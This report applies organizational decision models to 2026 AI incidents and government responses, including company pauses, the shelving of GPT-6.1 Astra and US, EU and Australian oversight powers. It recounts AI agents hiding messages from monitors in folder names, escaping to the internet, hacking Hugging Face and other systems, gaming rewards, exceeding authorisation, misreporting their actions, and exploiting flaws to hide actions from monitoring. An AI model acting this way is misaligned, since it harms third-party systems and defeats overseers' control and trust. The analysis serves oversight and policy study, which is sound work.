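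On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity made the package store unavailable. Engineers investigated the next day and found that someone or something had gained administrator privileges. They took the store offline, closed the security holes they had found and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

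Continuing on 27 June may have been reasonable, since a test of hacking ability ought to produce some probing, and a company that stopped every such test at the first alert would learn little about its models. However, a single actor with one memory would have known by 5 July that agents were communicating, had reached the internet before, and had just taken over a server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand the agents' messages. This matches cell 4 of Bendor and Hammond's table, where people may all want the same thing but the information doesn't reach whoever needs it.

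Model II also explains the repair. The alert came from a security tool, so it went to security staff, who treated the problem as a compromised server and rebuilt the server. This happened to wipe the message board, but the models that had learned to use one were unchanged, and they soon built another by hiding messages in folder names. Supporting Model III would require evidence that somebody had argued for stopping and lost, and OpenAI's account mentions advice but no such dispute.

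Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board that a team had seen in May. Responders investigated the June alert but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But staff would still have had to decide how to respond, and on 27 June the people on call had chosen to carry on.

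The best independent evidence doesn't cover most of these choices. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research produced a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the June advice or the repair of 5 and 6 July. Outsiders depend on OpenAI for information about those events, and its lawyers helped to run the response.

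### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, stopped the ExploitGym tests and told the public the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July the company stopped training and using the model mainly responsible. But on 29 July, staff found another version from the same family still handling a little traffic. Model II predicts this kind of gap between an order and its execution.

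In the wider slowdown, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code and reviewed the other jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have critical hacking abilities, and imposed stricter requirements on work with the model. When OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

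Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued throughout the slowdown. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place. Four days later, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

A Model I analyst can point out that OpenAI made real sacrifices and chose where to make them. The company said the work had brought great cost and delay to its research. It moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, as a company would if it wanted to reduce danger before recovering speed. Mia Glaese, a research leader at OpenAI, told reporters that the company would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development" (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Tightens AI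 Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*). Her remark states policy and can't show what she or anyone else had argued for in private.

On 20 September, an agent in another training run exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant the run to have no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools.

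OpenAI published its 30-minute rule for critical alarms a month before the stop on 20 September, which took several times as long. Staff may have given the alert a lower priority, so that the rule didn't apply, or the rule may have applied and staff took longer than it allowed. Only the alert's internal log could show which happened. Either way, an analyst who had read the rule and forecast a stop within the hour would have been wrong. Nine days after the stop, OpenAI recommended, among other proposals, that developers use an alert system that pauses a run automatically, which takes the decision away from whoever is on call (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

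OpenAI's second pause covered more kinds of work than its first, although the September incident did much less damage than the July attack. A simple version of Model I would predict the reverse, but a rational company could have raised its estimate of the danger after the second escape. In July, OpenAI could believe that its old safeguards had been too weak, whereas in September an agent got past the strengthened ones.

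Another explanation, from Model II, is that by September OpenAI had new monitors and had practised stopping and restarting its research. A third, from Model III, is that Altman had publicly supported a slower pace of development earlier in the month, and carrying on might have embarrassed him. The sequence of events fits all three explanations.

OpenAI paused training before the public knew about the incident, which weakens the popular explanation that companies pause only when the public finds out. The company disclosed the incident on 25 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes it as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. Executives could still have acted in anticipation of the public's reaction.

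OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, when nobody outside the company could still influence the decision. The restart was also partial, because OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement, which followed an exercise where the company's own agents tried to escape. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that connected the training environment to the outside.

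OpenAI repaired these and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that takes more effort. METR and Redwood had separately found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. The public evidence that it was safe to resume training therefore came largely from OpenAI, which had an interest in resuming.

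### Anthropic's halt

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to check its records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside testing company had left internet access open by mistake, and Anthropic had switched off the models' protections against hacking so the tests would measure their full abilities. On 4 August, the British government's AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident, from its own tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

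Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes how the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. Anthropic also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Each environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts, so Anthropic could remove some and continue training in the rest. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for a person to review them, and others needed a new version of the monitoring software.

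An experiment gave Anthropic a reason to choose these environments. Its researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating had been rewarded or could have been. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's released models did. If faulty environments are a major source of the danger, removing them can eliminate much of it with little sacrifice. In the stopping calculation, this is a partial measure with a high r and a low c. The experiment supports that reasoning, although Anthropic ran it on its own models and warned that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

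The best evidence for Model II comes from events earlier in the year. In February, after a model called Mythos Preview began gaming its rewards, Anthropic discarded three days of its training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments used in production for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the system, flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty, and required each repaired one to pass a new review. The August pause followed the same pattern of stopping, repairing, checking and resuming, which Anthropic's staff had already carried out once on a larger scale.

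Both companies also had people who let work continue after an alarm. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings about faulty environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. OpenAI's on-call staff advised against an interruption on 27 June, although OpenAI doesn't say how serious they thought the alert was. Since this happened at rival companies, the cause may be the nature of the job. A reviewer who sees many harmless alarms and the downsides of each interruption could easily get into the habit of letting work continue.

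A Model III analyst would look at who could take resources from whom. In early April, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. But Anthropic's account doesn't describe any opposition or concessions, so an analyst can't tell from it whether the security team won a contest or everyone agreed from the start.

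These April measures came before the incidents, so they count against the view that Anthropic sacrifices speed only when outsiders are watching, but they don't refute it. The public learned many of the details only from the August post, when the company had good reason to show that it had taken care. Freezing changes to training environments for a month is also a smaller sacrifice than stopping training for a month. Anthropic did not give a start date for the August pause, estimate the delay, or name the person who ordered it.

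### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded what the user had authorised and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. On 18 November, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

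Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a textbook application of a rule. OpenAI tests each model against a standard before release and doesn't release a model that falls short. It had also paused training its most capable models a week earlier, so it had little chance to correct the fault in time for October. On this reading, almost anyone in the same jobs would have made the same decision.

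But "didn't quite" suggests a close result, which leaves room for judgement. If OpenAI wrote down its standard before the tests, Model II explains the outcome well. If executives settled the standard after seeing the results, the people in the meeting mattered more. An outsider would need the dated document that set the standard to know which happened.

Jain also said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Here the trade-off was in the model's behavior. OpenAI had tried to correct what it called laziness, a tendency to slack off when a task got difficult, but a more persistent model is also more likely to continue without permission. Jain could have said the same thing at a company where everyone agreed, so the remark is not proof of bargaining between departments. Jain explained the decision, but that doesn't establish that Jain made it.

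The costs and benefits would also fit a Model I account. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it already had a strong product on the market and lost only an improvement. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside checks, and a release that went wrong would have helped his case. In favour of release, Anthropic launched a new model on the day of the report, and OpenAI's developer conference began the next day. An analyst can use these facts to justify either decision, which is Allison's old objection to the model.

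A comparison with GPT-6 Astra narrows the possibilities slightly. OpenAI released that model although it was the first to reach the company's Critical level for hacking, explaining that in its tests Astra was far more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. In one test, researchers tempted models to attack the surrounding computers instead of solving a very hard problem. The predecessor tried 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, was more deceptive than the model before it. OpenAI therefore released the model that had improved on its tests and withheld the one that had got worse, which is what a consistent standard would produce.

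This evidence isn't conclusive, because the escape of 20 September and the second pause came between the two decisions, and OpenAI might have judged the same results more harshly by the end of the month. The tests may also have missed something. In simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attack software suppliers without authorisation. A company can follow its standard faithfully and still release a risky model if it tests for the wrong behaviour.

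The decision was also easier than the one facing the company with the transcripts, because holding back a release disrupts little of the company's own work. Employees can keep using the model internally, subject to any other restrictions, and the company still benefits from what it learned in training. A company willing to delay a release may still be unwilling to switch off a system that writes its code.

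### Positions on a slower race

While the companies were making these decisions, their leaders and employees were arguing in public about how fast the whole industry should move. In the summer, employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for more coordination over the speed of AI development. Anthropic said many of its employees and some senior leaders had signed. The company itself supported a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace development together, as soon as possible. It distinguished this from pacing within one company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict.

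On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, posted "Dario is right". But a few days later, according to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

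Each position these players took is compatible with several motives. A chief executive who thinks he is in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to ask for an agreement, because his company would gain from a joint pause but lose from pausing alone. So does one who expects an agreement to protect his company's lead. Zuckerberg's position would make sense if the danger came mainly from each company's own system, so that each could remove it by delaying its own model. It would also suit a company that wanted to catch up. Public statements aren't enough to distinguish these motives, but later conduct can narrow the possibilities. A company that admits evaluators risks having them publish something damaging, whereas it risks little by agreeing with an essay.

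The events of 2023 help explain the employees' position. In both letters, the employees' power came from the company's dependence on its staff. The 2023 signatories threatened to leave, and a board of four people could quickly meet their demand. The 2026 signatories asked for coordination among rivals and governments, which no single employer could grant. An employer can agree with such a letter, as Anthropic did, and carry on much as before while it waits for the others.

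OpenAI still paused its most capable models five days after Zuckerberg's dissent, with no industry agreement in place. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back some training at around the same time, but they had not coordinated, at least not publicly. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, when it was over, and Anthropic described its own on 31 August, when most of the training had resumed, so neither company could have been relying on a public promise from the other. Both had found similar faults in their systems within a few weeks and responded in similar ways.

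### Why were the pauses partial?

No company stopped everything. The table sets out what each one stopped and what it allowed to continue.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models for release, and the largest run until 28 August | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Some small runs still on hold on 1 September |
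| OpenAI, from about 20 September | Training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
| Anthropic, in August | Outside hacking tests, its own tests briefly, and riskier training environments | Training in the other environments | Tests and most training resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plans to train the underlying model further | OpenAI still cited it as held back on 18 November |

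A rational company would stop the work that carried the most danger relative to its value. The choices in the table broadly fit, since the companies stopped training with risky tools and kept selling products that had more safeguards. A short pause also has a low c and gives a rival little time to catch up. But partial measures can be expensive in the long run. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it watches. Over ten weeks, that equals the computing that a complete two-week stop of that work would have left idle. A company that keeps this up indefinitely is not simply avoiding costs.

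OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Tan's model predicts that warning shots won't slow a race. OpenAI did slow down, but only for weeks, and it began releasing Astra six days after restarting its largest run. This is weak evidence against Tan's argument because that argument is about the overall race, not short interruptions to it.

The measures available to the companies explain more about how the pauses ended. Both companies restarted work piece by piece, as engineers moved each job to a more secure environment or finished the software to monitor it. The repair schedule largely set the length of the pause, and the work that engineers found easier to secure resumed first. If executives had weighed danger against delay for the company as a whole, they might have resumed most work on a single date. In July, OpenAI also lacked a quick way to halt all tests of a given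 type across the company, and it was still developing one in late August. Without one, a narrow and accurate stop was difficult.

A single careful person could have chosen every measure in the table, so a decision that falls between two extremes isn't necessarily a compromise. To show that bargaining produced these measures, an analyst would need evidence that some people wanted a longer stop and others wanted none. The most useful document would be the July advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which could be compared with what the company's leaders then did. If the group recommended the two-week pause and the leaders accepted it, there was little bargaining at that level. If it asked for six weeks and got two, the decision would be the first good case for Model III from a misalignment crisis.

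OpenAI's planned reforms suggest that there was at least room for bargaining. The company promised to clarify who has the right to decide when a misalignment incident calls for pausing work, isolating systems or restarting them, so this was probably unclear before. When nobody is sure who decides, people with strong views and a confident manner have more influence than their formal role gives them. On 27 June the decision to continue fell to whoever was on call, and in the weeks after 20 July it involved teams from across the company who reported to its executives.

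## How do governments decide when an AI system is reported out of control?

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the test they were watching, but an American official who heard that a company's AI system was out of control would first have to find out whether anyone in government had the power to stop it. Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates the use or development of AI (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026), so officials would have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

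### Who could order a stop?

The table is a reconstruction, based on how American law treats companies in general.

| Player | Most useful power | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| President | Directs federal agencies, and can make companies put defence orders first | No law plainly lets him switch off or seize a private AI system |
| Department of Commerce | Controls exports of chips and technology | Has no general power over what a company runs at home |
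| CAISSI, the government's AI testing body | Tests models that companies share with it | Cannot order a company to stop |
| Department of Justice | Prosecutes crimes, and can seize computers with a warrant | Needs evidence of a crime |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can ask a court to halt unfair or deceptive business practices | Exists to protect consumers and competition, and usually works slowly |
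| Congress | Summons witnesses and passes laws | Cannot give a company an order this week |
| States | Enforce their own laws in court | Have different rules, and the president wants to stop them regulating AI |

In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who seized a data centre could lose for the same reason. The Defense Production Act, which the fictional president in *AI 2027* uses to pool computing power, is meant to get things made, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover an order to switch something off. Many companies would probably comply with a call from the White House anyway, because they want its contracts and goodwill. But the outcome would then be a matter of bargaining, and would depend on who calls and how badly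 the company wants to continue.

Criminal law is also hard to apply here. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. The system in the transcripts hasn't broken into anything, and if an agent did break in during a test, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most relevant expertise but very little power. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

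California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to covering what the transcripts show. It gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company's lawyers could dispute nearly every part of that definition. Even if they lost, the company would only have to file a report and could keep the system running.

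### What Washington did in 2026

In June, President Trump issued an executive order to give officials a better view of new models before release. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. Early that month, Axios reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. By 14 September, Axios had reported that Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president.

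On 25 September, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Four days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they promised internal controls, internal teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The next day, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier.

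On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI). Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in technology. His three deputies come from the FTC, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

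The task force's first case was small. In tests between May and August, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed, and that Anthropic reported the episode itself. The task force replied that companies must disclose such incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

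*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. It is unclear what power the task force was using. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to notify the government, which suggests that its drafters did not think a general duty existed.

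The task force adopted the charter on 15 October, so its recommendations are due 120 days later, around 12 February 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among the deputies, took on designing a system for companies to report incidents. The following day, three agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training.

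At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A month earlier, Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa* had noted that the administration had not yet explained how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

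### One policy or several separate moves?

Nearly everything the White House did fits the single aim of keeping American companies ahead of China while making them responsible for their own accidents. The accord and the agencies' advice are voluntary. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He had already rejected a pause and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI harms (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). He applied the same policy when he told an interviewer that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The incident channel with China also fits this aim, because a state that intends to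 keep racing still gains from hearing about its rival's accidents.

Krasner would add that Trump appointed people who already agreed with him. David Sacks, the previous AI czar, is a partial exception. He has backed the idea of a slowdown and co-chairs the council writing the risk report. But he told AI company heads to stop pretending they needed permission to slow down, and a president who opposes regulation could say the same.

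An analyst who sees the government as several actors would start with the FTC. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead a task force that relies on the companies' cooperation while his agency investigates them. Hawley belongs to the president's party but opened his inquiry without waiting for the White House, and Florida's attorney general went to court.

The administration also had internal disputes. In November the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had carried out the June order and was helping Clayton oversee the accord. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says he had clashed with colleagues and the industry over how to increase oversight of leading models without burdensome regulation. It also reports that replacing him was one of the first tasks of Stephen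 Miller, the new White House chief of staff. The task force's charter had directed its findings to Trump and to Miller's predecessor, Susie Wiles, so one of the two intended recipients changed halfway through the work.

Cairncross's departure is the best evidence of bargaining inside the executive branch, but it isn't strong. An unnamed person told the newspaper that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job, and the report doesn't connect his removal to the clashes. A memo showing that he asked for compulsory testing and was overruled would be much stronger evidence.

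Many of the separate moves can be explained without a quarrel. After the summer's incidents, the FTC investigated companies, a senator opened an inquiry, and standards officials wrote guidance, which is what each of them normally does. The Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate prosecutors. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's memorandum of 13 October gives the group the job of "deconflicting" investigations by different parts of the department. A government that acted as one person would not need such a group, but investigations can conflict simply because offices don't know what the others are doing. Model II therefore explains much of the poor coordination, while the president's preferences explain the absence of binding federal rules.

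Bargaining becomes more important once Congress is involved, because a president can't dismiss senators. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI bill supported by every Democrat would still need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, so supporters would need 11 Republican senators and 40 more votes in the House. A law that Trump opposes therefore depends on the votes of fairly reluctant Republicans. Wiblin, who favours stronger rules, expects votes for a strong bill to be hard to find but sees signs of large majorities for narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports to Congress.

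### Twelve weeks in Australia

A government that relies on a company to report an incident can't respond until the company does so. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. A parliamentary hearing followed.

OpenAI apparently took until August to discover the access, which suggests its monitoring was weak. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

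On a Model I account, OpenAI weighed the embarrassment of reporting the incident against the risk that someone else would reveal it. In August it was already answering for the Hugging Face attack, so it would not have wanted to admit another incident or be accused of hiding one. That calculation could equally justify reporting in August or in September.

A Model II analyst would ask whether OpenAI had a procedure for telling a foreign government. The company had a rule for paging its own engineers, but if it had none for this, investigators and lawyers would have had to improvise one. OpenAI admits that it habitually collects several cases before disclosing them, which supports this account. A Model III account would need evidence that someone at OpenAI wanted to tell Canberra sooner and was overruled, and nobody has publicly described such a dispute. Model II is the best supported of the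 three, although it requires the least evidence about what people wanted.

A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of discovery, a report on 10 September would have been on time only if it had found out on or after 26 August. Such a rule doesn't shorten the weeks before the company finds out. In 1962, by contrast, the American government found the missiles itself.

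The models also explain the Australian response differently. The access was months old by the time of the hearing, so there was probably little left to stop. A rational government with limited power over a foreign company might choose publicity because it takes little effort. A Model II analyst would say that parliaments hold hearings because they have committees and procedures for doing so. On the bargaining account, members of parliament gain from questioning a foreign company in public, even if ministers would rather settle the matter quietly. Evidence of what ministers asked OpenAI for before the hearing would help distinguish these accounts.

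### A clearer power in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has a legal power that Washington lacks. It can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Companies with the riskiest models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. But these powers were written for models on the European market, and a company that used a suspect system only for its own research might argue that they don't apply.

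The Commission might also hesitate to use its powers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, describes a European retreat from safety towards competitiveness, partly because of industry pressure and fear of an American backlash. If the Commission had to weigh those pressures, a European decision could involve as much bargaining as an American one, even though the law specifies who decides. Britain has a much better-funded testing institute than the United States but no frontier AI law for it to enforce.

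Outsiders cannot see how China's leaders make such decisions, which limits its value as a test of a centralised system. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that Beijing cannot accept agreements that give third parties access to confidential models and training processes. Each side may therefore receive warnings through the new incident channel that it cannot check.

### Powers arranged in advance

Chatham House published its paper in March 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its argument is that governments are unlikely to agree on binding AI rules in normal times but might do so after a crisis, as they did on nuclear safety after the Chernobyl disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that crises lead to better rules when institutions and expertise already exist. They propose several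 preparations:

- crisis powers for governments, with trigger conditions defined beforehand and democratic accountability
- formal authority for AI safety institutes to respond to a crisis, so that they do more than advise
- technical means of shutting down a model
- draft treaties with agreed "red lines", ready for use
- diplomatic back-channels and contacts between experts

These proposals would limit bargaining by using routines that settle in advance who decides. One of their two assumptions about that decision is that a crisis weakens vetoes. In 2026 the two rivals agreed on an incident channel, but the American president still opposed binding rules after the summer's incidents. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that those incidents did too little damage to be the kind of crisis they meant.

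They also assume that someone credible will declare that a trigger condition has been met. In the United States that would naturally be CAISSI, but the Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention. The wording of the trigger also matters. "Unauthorised access to a government computer" is fairly easy to establish, and the Medicare case would meet it. "Evidence of deliberate deception" would cover the transcripts, but officials would then argue over them as the company's executives did.

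*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, makes a proposal that relies much less on a central decision. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents, which he called "normal accidents", are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct errors. Jackson expects AI agents to cause many such accidents, costing from millions to billions of dollars. He concludes that countries should compete over the benefits left after paying for the damage, so a country that copes well with accidents could overtake one that developed advanced AI first.

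Jackson wants individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and local, state and national governments all to prepare, as they did for civil defence and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He includes an AI version of "See Something, Say Something", the American campaign that asked the public to report suspicious activity. This approach assumes that many people can act without waiting for the president, as a hospital could by disconnecting an AI agent that starts deleting records. It also assumes that they can see the problem, but outsiders can't see when a system inside a company is deceiving its developer.

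Widespread preparation also needs a national agency that infrastructure operators know and trust. In the United States this is mainly the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helped write October's voluntary advice but has no place on Clayton's task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said that without CISA the group could struggle to work with those operators. On 25 November, the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* cites figures from a congressional hearing on 19 November showing that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025.

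## What should forecasters and planners change if bargaining decides?

A forecaster who treats a company or a government as one actor mainly needs to know how strong the evidence against the AI system is and what would be lost by stopping it. If bargaining decides the outcome, the forecaster also needs to know whose votes are in doubt, what would change them, and what the losing side can do next. The example below and the predictions drawn from it are reconstructions, and the example's numbers are invented.

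### Ten members with different thresholds

Suppose a committee of ten decides whether to stop a suspect system. All ten agree on p, the probability that it is misaligned, but each votes to stop only once p reaches a personal threshold. The thresholds are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. A stop needs six votes, so the committee stops the system when p reaches 0.45, the sixth-lowest threshold.

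Evidence that raises p from 0.20 to 0.44 more than doubles the estimated danger, but the system keeps running. The cautious side gains one vote when p reaches 0.40, but its motion still fails, 5 to 5 instead of 4 to 6. If p then rises one more percentage point, to 0.45, the motion passes and the committee stops the system. An outsider who saw only the decisions might conclude that the committee had ignored months of evidence and then panicked over a small change.

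If members with thresholds of 0.15 and 0.20 replace those at 0.45 and 0.50, the sixth-lowest threshold becomes 0.20, and the new committee stops the system on evidence that was too weak to make the old one act. The average threshold falls only from 0.40 to 0.34. A forecaster who followed the average would expect a slightly more cautious committee and miss that the committee's threshold for acting has dropped by more than half.

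Members can have different thresholds without disagreeing about the AI system. With the numbers from the earlier stopping calculation, a full stop is worthwhile once p exceeds q + 0.04, where q is the added chance that a rival takes the lead. The member with a threshold of 0.45 may put q at 0.41. If a rival announced a credible pause and all ten members halved their estimates of q, the original committee would stop at a p of about 0.25. With p at 0.30, the committee would therefore stop after such an announcement, but probably not after reading another batch of transcripts.

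### Evidence, compromises and leaks

With p at 0.30, the researchers have four votes and need the members at 0.40 and 0.45. Another alarming memo has no effect on the member at 0.05, who already agrees, and the member at 0.85 probably can't be persuaded. Of the two pivotal members, one may want to know whether the deception occurs outside tests, and the other how long restarting the system would take. A general report on the strength of the evidence might answer neither question. For each new finding, a forecaster should ask whether a pivotal member will see it, trust it and care about it.

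Outsiders can't observe members' thresholds, and members may not know their own. Before any crisis, planners can ask each member to write down which findings would make them vote to stop, and researchers can design tests around the answers. A member could still change position later, but would have to explain why. But anyone who obtained these answers would know which two members to lobby.

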